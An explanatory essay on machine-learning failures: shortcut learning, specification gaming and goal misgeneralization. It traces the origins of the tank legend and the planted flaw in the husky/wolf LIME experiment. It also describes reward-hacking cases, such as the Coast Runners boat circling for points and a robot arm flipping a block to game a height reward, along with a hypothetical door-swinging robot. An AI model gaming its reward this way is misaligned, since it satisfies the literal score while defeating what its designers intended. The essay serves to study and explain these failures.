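# What the tank story, the husky classifier and the boat-racing agent show about AI failures

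## What are the three kinds of failure, and how can they be told apart?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Designers choose what a system learns from and how it is scored, but they do not directly choose what it learns, so the result is sometimes not what they intended. Writers on the risks of AI tend to introduce this problem with a story, often one of the same three.

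In the tank story, a neural network (a program built from many simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training) learned to pick out photographs that contained tanks, and it passed its test. But the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect the weather. In the husky story, a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves had snow around them. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the classifier then answered "wolf" wherever there was snow and "husky" wherever there was none, whatever the animal looked like. In the boat story, an agent (a program that chooses actions) steered a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible,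 but they had also given it points for hitting green blocks along the track. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

In each story, a system did well by some measure without doing what people wanted, but the lesson depends on the kind of failure. Krakovna and colleagues blame failures like the boat's on a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They expect progress to make the problem harder, because a strong algorithm can find a loophole that a weak one would miss. Other systems fail because they break down in unfamiliar conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a system risks only accidents due to incompetence, whereas an agent that stays skilful while pursuing the wrong goal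 can reach arbitrarily bad states. A classifier that simply broke is therefore weak evidence for a warning about capable systems that pursue goals nobody chose. Similarly, a case in which points were awarded for the wrong things shows little about what happens when they are awarded for the right ones.

### How systems learn and how developers test them

In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match them. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of labels. The system acts in an environment, a formula calculates the reward from the results, and training pushes the system towards actions that increase it.

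Before relying on a system, developers test it on examples it has not seen. For a held-out test, they usually shuffle the examples they have collected, train the system on one part and test it on the rest. Both parts then come from the same training distribution, the range of situations or data from which the system learns. This test exposes a system that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose a rule based on a coincidental pattern in the whole collection, because the test examples contain that pattern too. To detect such a rule, developers need a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later.

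Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the point with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and held-out pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on the held-out pictures. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

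At least three rules would have passed that held-out test, one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People looking at the pictures would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the alternatives. This condition, in which several rules or goals fit the training feedback equally well, is called underspecification. The rule a network learns then depends partly on how its designers built it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, could not have learned the positional rule at all.

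### The failures defined

A hypothetical delivery robot makes the definitions easier to compare. Its job is to pick up parcels inside a building and take them out through the door. It can fail in several ways, but in each case someone watching from a distance would see only that it does not deliver parcels.

Suppose the designers taught the robot's camera system to recognise parcels from labelled photographs, and every parcel in those photographs had brown tape. The system learned to look for brown tape, and it passed its held-out test because the parcels there had brown tape too. Then the supplier switched to white tape, and the robot now fumbles, passing parcels by or closing its gripper on the air beside them. This is shortcut learning, in which a system learns a rule that works until the situation changes. The rule relies on a spurious feature, a property that goes with the right answer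 in the training data but not in general.

Spurious features can occur even in carefully taken photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to label grass as "cow" and then miss a cow on a beach. They add that collecting more pictures does not solve the problem, because the systematic link between animal and background persists.

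Now suppose that the robot identifies parcels correctly, but its designers, wanting an easy way to count deliveries, gave it one point each time a sensor on the door registered a movement. The robot learns to stand at the door and swing it back and forth. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, and define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. In both cases, the behaviour appears in the same setting the system was trained in, because training succeeded in teaching it to earn the reward.

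In the remaining version, the designers got the reward right: one point for each parcel that leaves the building through the door. But in every building where the robot trained, the door was at the east end. When its owners move it to a building with the door at the west end, it picks up each parcel, steers round the furniture and sets the parcel down against the east wall. This is goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes it as a system learning an unintended goal that fits everything it saw in training and leads to unwanted behaviour only when circumstances change. The paper attributes this to underspecification. In the robot's case, "take parcels to the door" and "take parcels to the east end" earned identical rewards in training because the door was always in the east. The paper attributes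 specification gaming to a flawed specification. It treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the possible sources of misalignment, and notes that they can combine.

Shah and colleagues count a system as pursuing a goal if its behaviour looks like good performance of some task. The system does not have to represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire for it.

Capability failure differs from goal misgeneralization in that the system loses its competence after a distribution shift, so its behaviour serves no recognisable goal. Shah and colleagues deliberately caused a capability failure in an agent that moved around a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did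 nothing coherent. The delivery robot with the brown-tape rule ends up in much the same state once the tape is white. Its case involves both shortcut learning and capability failure, because the first term describes what the robot learned and the second describes what happened when the rule stopped working.

### Where the failure enters

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. The design objective is what they use to build the system, such as a reward formula or a set of labels. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. If all three match, the system does what its designers wanted. In a failure, two of them differ, and it helps to know which two.

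For the robot at the swinging door, the ideal objective is delivered parcels and the design objective is sensor readings. Its behaviour matches the design objective almost perfectly, so the gap is between the ideal and design objectives. Shah and colleagues place specification gaming in this gap, and note that many researchers call problems there "outer" misalignment.

With the robot that heads east, ideal and design agree, because a point for each parcel through the door is a fair statement of what the owners want. The robot's behaviour differs from both, because it carries parcels to the east end. The gap is between design and revealed objective, where Shah and colleagues place goal misgeneralization, or "inner" misalignment. It did not show during training because "to the door" and "to the east end" described the robot's behaviour equally well in the old buildings. According to Shah and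 colleagues, a system has no single revealed objective that holds across all environments.

Their scheme does not assign a gap to shortcut learning as such, or to capability failure, but its logic extends fairly easily to the brown-tape robot. The labels on the robot's training photographs were correct, so the wish and the blueprint agreed, and the fault again lies between the blueprint and the behaviour. The scheme is less useful when a system flails, because no objective describes flailing well. The position of the gap therefore separates specification gaming from everything else, but it does not separate a robot that fumbles from one that goes confidently to the wrong wall.

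### Three questions to ask in order

*Did the system score well on the signal its designers gave it, while doing something they did not want?* If so, the case is specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that when designers have misspecified a reward, the system behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on because it is pursuing something else. To use invented numbers, suppose a robot working as intended would deliver ten parcels in an hour. In that hour, the robot at the swinging door might set off its sensor four hundred times and collect four hundred points, while the robot that heads east would carefully move ten parcels and collect no points.

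The test works only if one takes the score when the unwanted behaviour occurs. During training, the robot that heads east scored as well as any robot with the intended goal, so a high training score doesn't help identify the kind of failure. Developers often stop calculating the reward once training ends, so one may have to work out what reward the behaviour would have received in training. This is easy if the reward came from a door sensor, but harder if it came from human judges, because somebody has to establish whether they would have approved.

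*If the signal was right, was the situation new?* If a system fails on the kind of case it trained on, even though the signal was correct, it has not learned its task, and the obvious remedy is more or better training. Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization appear only after a shift, and the shift has to change something that never varied in training. The delivery robot would have had no trouble in a new building with different carpets, as long as the door was still at the east end.

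An agent can also cause the change itself. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that trained in short games in which monsters were nearly always present, and learned to collect shields against them. In longer games it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer of the apples that earned it reward. An investigator who checks only whether someone changed the equipment or the surroundings can miss this kind of shift, because it happened simply as the game ran.

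*In the new situation, was the behaviour still competent and directed at something?* One practical test is to look for another nontrivial task that the system does nearly as well as possible. The robot excels at "carry parcels to the east end", so its failure is one of goals. No comparable task fits a gripper that closes on air. The answer also depends on the robot's training. If it had learned in a single building, it might have memorised a sequence of turns and driven into the furniture in a new one. This is why Langosco and colleagues list training varied enough to produce robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralization.

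The experiment with the coloured spheres suggests why it matters whether an agent lacks competence or competently does the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues replaced the agent's helpful partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and ran up penalty after penalty, although its inputs included the rewards it was getting. Its total fell far below zero, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1, so competence made the outcome worse. That is one game with penalties built into it, and in a setting where the lowest possible score is zero, the two failures would be equally bad.

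Competence is much harder to judge in a classifier than in an agent. Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning partly for this reason. An agent's capabilities correspond roughly to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal to its grasp of what earns reward, so an observer can see one survive without the other. A classifier only outputs a label. When it calls a husky in the snow a wolf, one can describe it as bad at recognising wolves or good at recognising snow, and the output is the same either way. Shah and colleagues allow the second description, under which the husky classifier had a misgeneralized goal. The delivery robot is easier to judge because it has to act on its labels, and it gets nothing done when the parcels have white tape on them.

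## Did the tank story happen, and what would it show if it had?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published one of the fullest versions of the tank story in 2008. In his telling, the US Army wanted a neural network that could detect camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each group. The network then classified the remaining 100 photographs without a mistake. The researchers gave it to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. As in the usual version, the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

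Yudkowsky used the story in an argument about the goals of advanced AI, but he warned that it might not be true and said he had never found an original source. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, searched for one and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the events probably never happened.

### The search for a source

Branwen collected more than twenty versions, most of them published between 1992 and 2017. None can be traced to a record of the experiment. Authors who cite a source usually cite a fairly recent retelling, such as *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus.

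In a 2011 video, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described two mistakes involving perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. He had a part in the first story, which was about music, but for the tank story he gave no names or date and placed the events only at "one of our research institutions". In the music story, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky went through the scores, noticed that the notes in a bottom corner of the page were enough to tell the two groups apart, and heard from his friend that he had guessed right. In his version of the tank story, someone had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light.

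The details also vary between tellings. In the Dreyfuses' article, the tanks stood in sunshine and the empty woods lay under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. In Blay Whitby's 2012 beginner's guide to AI, the army drove its tanks in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch for the empty range, so the network learned the angle of the shadows. In N. Katherine Hayles's 2006 version, the network told real tanks from plywood ones. Lecture notes from Rice University (2002) set the story in the Gulf War, with the network controlling unmanned tanks that fired at nothing or at everything. Chris Brew recalled in 2017 that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

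Some retellings dropped earlier warnings that the story might not be true. The Dreyfuses' article introduced it as a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left the word out when he used almost the same passage in a book that year, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neil Fraser told the story on a web page in 1998, with the 200 photographs, the perfect score and the Pentagon's second test, and conceded that it might be apocryphal. A 2003 textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur presents the project as real, but may have drawn on Fraser's page. It gives the same numbers and ends with nearly the same joke, about the government as the "proud owner" of an expensive weather detector.

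Kaufman had other reasons to doubt the story. It is appealing to repeat because it lets listeners feel superior to the experts of the day, but the people in it were experts. Many people would have worked on such a project, and none has come forward to correct the record. He had also assumed that the events could only have happened in the five or ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that point in 2017 after a reader showed him 1964 research on the problem.

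The lack of records is weaker evidence against the tank story than it would usually be, because military research can stay secret. Branwen replies that half a century is long enough for declassified reports or spin-off projects to appear, and that his searches for "tanks" in the early neural network literature mostly turned up chemical mixing vats. This makes the story unlikely as told, though a similar mishap could still have happened without anyone writing it down.

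### A question from the audience

The 1964 research did take place. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) described a method for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. A first layer of calculations made small decisions about local areas of the image, and later layers combined them. In a 1991 foreword that Branwen quotes, Kanal recalled that the method recognised tanks well enough for the Army agency funding it to classify the final reports, and that the promised money then went to a group working on a rival optical technique. Neither the paper nor the foreword mentions a failure, or any further test that could have revealed one.

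The system may have been unable to make the mistake. In a 1962 report, Kanal and four colleagues discussed the Laplacian, an operation that they wrote "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest digital form, it replaces each point's brightness with the sum of its four neighbours' brightness minus four times its own. If better weather adds the same amount *c* to every point, the output changes by 4*c* − 4*c* = 0.

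But sunlight also casts shadows, and their edges survive this operation, so it would not have prevented the mistake in the Dreyfuses' version, where the network learned whether the woods had shadows in them. Branwen's better evidence is that the 1964 photographs appear to have been taken from too low an altitude to show clouds, and that the lighting looks similar throughout. In his introduction, he asserts that the researchers built their dataset correctly and could not have run into the problem. His evidence supports the more careful position he takes later, where he calls the 1964 paper's account of its image processing somewhat opaque and says only that it is unclear to him whether the method could have learned overall brightness.

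Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, claimed in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He wrote that about fifty years earlier, a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles had shown how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said he had remarked that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day, and had suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not mention anyone checking whether this was true.

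Branwen combines these pieces into a conjectured history. In it, Fredkin asked his question at a talk on Kanal and Randall's project, and nobody in the room could settle it. People who liked the objection repeated it, and they came to describe the possible flaw as one that had actually occurred. Kanal and Randall published nothing to contradict the rumour because their results were classified and they had moved to other work. The story still lacked an account of how the researchers discovered their mistake, so different tellers invented different ones. One version reached Hubert Dreyfus, already a well-known critic of AI, whose article and book put it in print.

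This history is plausible, but the links between its parts are guesses. Fredkin was recalling a remark from half a century earlier, and he didn't name the speaker or the project. He remembered somebody training a random net, whereas Kanal stressed that his group had calculated its weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Other groups were testing pattern recognition on aerial photographs at the time. Apart from Brew's pigeons, there is almost no evidence that the story spread between the early 1960s and the early 1990s.

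One detail does favour Fredkin. He remembered the tanks in sunshine, which matches the versions from 1992, 1994 and 1997 in Branwen's collection that specify the weather. Tanks under cloud first appear in the collection with Fraser's page. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the early versions were independent, but they could all descend from Hubert Dreyfus, who appears to have told a similar story in a 1991 BBC documentary.

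### What the held-out photographs could show

Whether or not the story is true, we can use Yudkowsky's numbers to calculate how much the researchers could have learned from each test. Suppose the network could have learned one of three rules. With a tank rule, it answers "tank" when the photograph contains a tank and, for simplicity, never errs. With a weather rule, it answers "tank" when the day is cloudy. With a memorised list, it answers correctly on the 100 training photographs and guesses on all others. Half the photographs in every set contain tanks.

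| Photographs | Tank rule | Weather rule | Memorised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 used for training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The 100 held out from the same collection | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| New photographs, tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud | 100% | 0% | about 50% |

The held-out test is very good at catching memorisation, because a network that has only memorised its training photographs has to guess on new ones. If each guess has a one in two chance of being right, the chance of getting all 100 right is (1/2)^100, less than one in 10^30. The researchers in the story could safely conclude that their network had learned something general about their photographs.

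They could not conclude that it had learned to recognize tanks, because the tank rule and the weather rule give the same answer on every photograph in the collection. Reshuffling the photographs would not help, and neither would adding another thousand from the same cloudy and sunny days.

The weather rule is right on 50% of the new photographs, however often the weather is cloudy. Suppose it is cloudy in a share *q* of the photographs with tanks and in the same share of those without. The rule answers "tank" when it is cloudy, so it is right on a share *q* of the tank photographs and a share 1 − *q* of the rest. Each group makes up half of the total, so the rule's accuracy is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½.

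The same worthless rule can seem accurate if tanks are rarer. Suppose that one photograph in ten contains a tank and one in five is cloudy, with no connection between the two. The weather rule is then right on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 of the photographs, or 74%. A network that always output "no tank" would score 90%. To interpret an accuracy figure, one has to know what a rule that cannot detect tanks would have scored on the same photographs.

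The link between weather and tanks doesn't have to be perfect to mislead a researcher, either. If ten of the original 200 photographs broke the pattern, the weather rule would still score 95% on the whole collection. On average, five of those exceptions would fall in the held-out half. A researcher who looked only at the score might be pleased with it, but comparing the five misclassified photographs would offer a good chance of noticing that the classifier was relying on the sky.

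Ten photographs from outside the collection would probably have exposed the mistake, while another thousand from the original days would have left it hidden. If half of such outside photographs contain tanks and the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present, the weather rule has a one in two chance of being right on each photograph and a one in 1,024 chance of being right on ten in a row. The researchers could have prevented the mistake by photographing tanks and empty forest on the same days.

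This arithmetic can't show which rule a real network would learn. Branwen thinks a modern image classifier would be much less likely than a 1960s perceptron to rely on brightness. Developers commonly rescale images to even out their overall brightness, and train on extra copies darkened, brightened, cropped or recoloured. Convolutional networks are built to find edges and small shapes. Developers also tend to start with a network already trained on a million or more varied pictures, then adjust it for the task.

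They can also check which parts of a picture affect the answer. Henderson and Rothe, who cited Yudkowsky's version of the story as a motivation for their visualisation tool *Picasso* (2017), tried this on a picture of a tank. Covering the treads affected a standard classifier's answer, but covering the sky did not. This demonstration on one network does not establish how often networks rely on the relevant parts of a picture.

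Most of these safeguards also address reliance on brightness specifically. Darkening a photograph of a wolf in snow does not remove the snow, and a convolutional network can recognise grass as easily as a cow. So mistakes caused by the weather could become rare while mistakes caused by backgrounds remained common.

### Different versions, different faults

Branwen points out that the versions of the story do not all describe the same fault, though people who tell it tend to treat them as interchangeable. In some versions, the network fails on new photographs of the kind it trained on. This is overfitting, of which the memorised list is an extreme case. The system fits its training examples so closely that it does badly even on others from the same source.

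The usual explanation, that the network learned the lighting, describes a different failure from overfitting. In a 2001 book, Andrew Ilachinski told of a network that learned every image in its database but did no better than chance on images from outside its training set, because it had learned the lighting. That explanation works only if the new images came from somewhere else, since a network that had learned the lighting would have correctly classified new images from the same collection. More photographs of the same kind would help against overfitting, but they would not stop a network from relying on the lighting.

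In the versions by Yudkowsky, Fraser and the Dreyfuses, the network fails on newly taken photographs, which makes the failure distribution shift. In the Dreyfuses' version, the researchers returned to the same woods. The trees and tanks were the same, but the weather no longer correlated with the presence of tanks, and that change alone ruined the network's performance. If this happened, it was shortcut learning and not specification gaming, because the photographs were labeled correctly.

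The Dreyfuses also noted that it is hard to judge whether a classifier is competent. When a network makes an unexpected association, they wrote, one could equally well say that it had been using a different definition all along.

Whitby's version, which he calls an urban myth, is unusual because a correct answer made the researchers suspicious. They gave the network a picture in which a sand dune completely hid the tank, and the network still classified it as "tank" because the picture came from the morning session. No accuracy score would have revealed a problem, because the answer counted as right even though the tank wasn't visible.

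After telling the story, Alexander Harrowell (2017) added that the medical school at St Thomas' Hospital in London had found that its own network "had learned that their successful students were usually white". He named no source for this claim. Branwen objects that, even if true, it describes a different problem. Clouds and tanks were linked only because of when the photographs were taken. A link between students' race and their success at a school may also appear in next year's students, and the network would then pass a test on new data.

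Such a network could still be the wrong way to choose students. A school might consider selection by race unfair however well it predicted results, or the results themselves might reflect unequal treatment at the school. Predicting how many students would graduate if the school changed whom it admitted would also require knowing what causes success. Photographing tanks in all weathers would completely fix the problem in the tank story, but the medical school has no equivalent fix.

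### Whether people should keep telling it

Branwen thinks writers should stop using the story, even as a warning. In his view, discussion of AI risk already borrows too much from fiction, and people need measurements, not a legend, to learn how often datasets mislead networks and how badly. He cites Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), which tested a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of images on the cars in another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious loss but well short of the total collapse in the tank story. Researchers who build tools for diagnosing such problems also need real cases to try them on.

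He also fears that the story makes listeners complacent, because they may conclude that neural networks are toys, or that their failures are amusing and easy to diagnose by comparing a few photographs. He contrasts such failures with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network that otherwise works flawlessly. His worry is reasonable, but he cites no evidence about what listeners conclude.

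Branwen also objects that the story distracts people from a more dangerous problem, which is training a system towards the wrong objective. Better photographs would fix the Army's network, and he argues that problems of this sort tend to be self-limiting anyway. But more data cannot fix a reward for the wrong thing, and like Krakovna and colleagues, he expects better algorithms to make that problem worse.

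Fraser took the opposite view in 1998, writing that the story might be apocryphal "but it doesn't really matter", because it perfectly illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks. David Gerhard, in a 2003 technical report, also thought the story was probably apocryphal but reflected a real difficulty. This view is defensible when the story is used to explain a mechanism. Teachers often use invented examples, and the held-out test in the story would fail to reveal that a network had learned the weather whether or not the events happened.

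An invented example cannot show that real networks learn such rules, that competent researchers miss them, or how serious the mistakes are. Documented accidents of the same kind exist and can show these things. Writers also disagree about what the tank story illustrates. Fraser thought the biggest problem was that nobody can analyse a network with more than a few dozen neurons. The Dreyfuses concluded that a network must resemble the human brain, down to its initial connections and its socialisation, to generalise as people do. Goodacre, Neal and Kell, writing for chemists in 1994, told their readers to choose their training data carefully. Without a real experiment, there is no network that other researchers could retrain on balanced photographs to see which of these explanations holds up.

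The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm caused by AI, nevertheless lists the story as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. The entry describes the story as "potentially apocryphal", but also names the US government as the alleged developer, deployer and victim of the system. It dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not estimated. That day, a commenter whom Branwen quotes wrote that the story was probably apocryphal and that he had been unable to trace it.

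The entry has three reports: Branwen's own investigation, one about a simulation of supplies on a crewed spaceflight, and a 2022 list in which the AI Incident Database named the tank story as a candidate for removal because it might be apocryphal. An automatic classifier put the entry in the category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although in every version where the weather explains the failure, the network's only fault was to sort photographs by the wrong feature.

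## What did the husky and wolf classifier show, and is there better evidence?

Unlike the tank network, the husky classifier certainly existed, but its builders meant it to fail. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for explaining a classifier's answers. To test whether such explanations would help people notice a flaw, the researchers "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

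### A flaw planted on purpose

The researchers picked 20 photographs by hand, with snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies. They ran each photograph through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and took the numbers from an early stage of its processing. They then used these numbers to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The early stages of such networks mostly register edges, colours and textures, so using them probably made snow even easier to pick up. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or any light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

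The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs again with explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

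| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, the 12 students who mentioned snow also suggested other patterns. Afterwards, the students were much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

The numbers measure how people use explanations. They don't show how often classifiers learn to rely on backgrounds, because Ribeiro and colleagues made sure that this one would. The experiment was also small and had no comparison group. Some students might have thought of snow just because they saw the same ten pictures and answered the same question a second time.

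### How the explanations work

The method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs on altered inputs. To explain why the classifier called a particular husky a wolf, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies, each with a different random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, and highlights the patches with the largest weights in that formula.

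Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph has only three patches: dog, trees and snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the intact picture, 0.88 with the dog greyed out, 0.87 with the trees greyed out and 0.20 with the snow greyed out. A formula that fits all four results is

probability of "wolf" = 0.15 + 0.02 × dog + 0.03 × trees + 0.70 × snow,

where each word stands for 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is not. LIME would highlight the snow.

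With more patches, no simple formula fits every copy exactly, so LIME finds the best approximation. If *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for an altered copy *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the formula's prediction, LIME chooses the weights that minimise the sum of π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² over all the copies. The factor π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the formula's accuracy matters most for those copies. LIME also limits the number of patches in the formula, because people could not make sense of hundreds of weights.

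A LIME explanation covers only one picture and close variations of it, and the classifier may treat other pictures differently. LIME also can't explain every rule, because it works by pointing to parts of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". LIME would have similar trouble with a network that measured a photograph's overall brightness, as in some versions of the tank story.

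Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested explanations more rigorously. They used three tasks and 1,150 online participants, and one task had a similar set of wolves and huskies. Participants studied pictures together with the classifier's answers and either one type of explanation or none. They then had to predict the classifier's answers for new pictures, without explanations. By the last of three sessions on the husky task, people who had seen no explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen the most helpful type. A group that had seen uninformative highlighting scored 61.4%, so the improvement did not come from looking at the pictures more closely.

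Their results do not include LIME, but they support the claim that highlighting can help people notice a rule based on the background. However, no type of explanation helped overall when the pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier had got half of them wrong. This may be because highlighted snow immediately suggests a rule, while people shown a highlighted animal still have to guess which of its features mattered.

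### How the planted flaw became an accident

Later accounts often present the classifier's reliance on snow as a surprise. UC Irvine's *Husky or wolf?* (2017) describes a talk by Sameer Singh, one of the three researchers behind LIME. According to the article, one of his students had created the classifier in a few hours, and it "seemed to work—at first". In an essay from the same year, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk used the classifier as his example of a neural network that had learned incorrectly. Branwen traced Nikolaychuk's reference to the LIME experiment, found that the flaw was deliberate, and joked that in 25 years students might hear the story told as one about ecologists who had trained a network to count wolves.

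*Chihuahua or Muffin?*, an undated post by the AI company Aveni, describes researchers who built a model that did well until they examined it with interpretability tools and "found something odd". The post also moves the snow from the wolves to the huskies, much as tellers of the tank story swapped the sunshine and the clouds. Even researchers who know the experiment well can make the flaw sound like a chance discovery. Colin and colleagues write in their summary that Ribeiro's team trained a classifier on a biased dataset and "found" that it consistently used the background.

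The husky and wolf experiment shows only that a classifier can learn to detect snow from 20 photographs in which snow perfectly separates the two animals, which there was little reason to doubt. If snow had separated them by accident, the result would have been evidence about ordinary practice, which the tank story could not supply.

### Why training favours a shortcut

The 20 photographs were a case of underspecification, because a rule based on the animals' faces could have fitted them as well as one based on snow. Geirhos and colleagues explain that shortcut learning happens when an unintended rule fits the data and the learning procedure favours that rule over the intended one. They use the term inductive bias for the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others, and trace it to the network's design, its training data, the formula that scores its errors and the procedure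 that adjusts its connections.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a formula for scoring errors that, according to Geirhos and colleagues, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If the network gives the right answer for a photograph a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, and the push on its output towards the right answer is proportional to 1 − *p*. At the start of training, *p* is about 0.5. Once the network has learned to detect snow and *p* has risen to 0.99, 1 − *p* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The push is then a fiftieth as strong as it was, so further training does little to teach the network about ears or muzzles.

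One photograph of a wolf on grass would change this. The snow rule might give "wolf" a probability of 0.01 for that photograph, making the push 0.99, as much as 99 ordinary photographs produce together. A few exceptions can therefore strongly discourage a shortcut, although a large network may memorise them and keep using the snow for everything else.

The features that are easiest for a network to use may not be the easiest for a person. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is useful in ordinary photographs, and these networks rely on it so heavily that they largely ignore shape. The same researchers compare such cases to an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent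 ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell.

A network that has learned a shortcut can still generalise, but in a direction nobody intended. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep". It had successfully applied its rule to a new picture, but the rule responded to hillsides rather than sheep.

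### Flaws that nobody planted

The LIME paper contains a better but rarely retold example of shortcut learning than the huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using *20 Newsgroups*, a public collection of online discussion group messages. The classifier was right on 94.0% of the held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

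To estimate how such a classifier would perform elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version after manually removing many of the words that would not generalise.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| After removing misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would be right on half of the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little that applied to them. A developer who compared the two versions on held-out posts would have chosen the worse one. Headers and names explain only part of the original's loss in accuracy, because the cleaned version also lost almost 20 percentage points, and web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways. Ribeiro and colleagues did not create the dataset's problems, but they chose it because they knew about them. They add that many researchers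 had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise.

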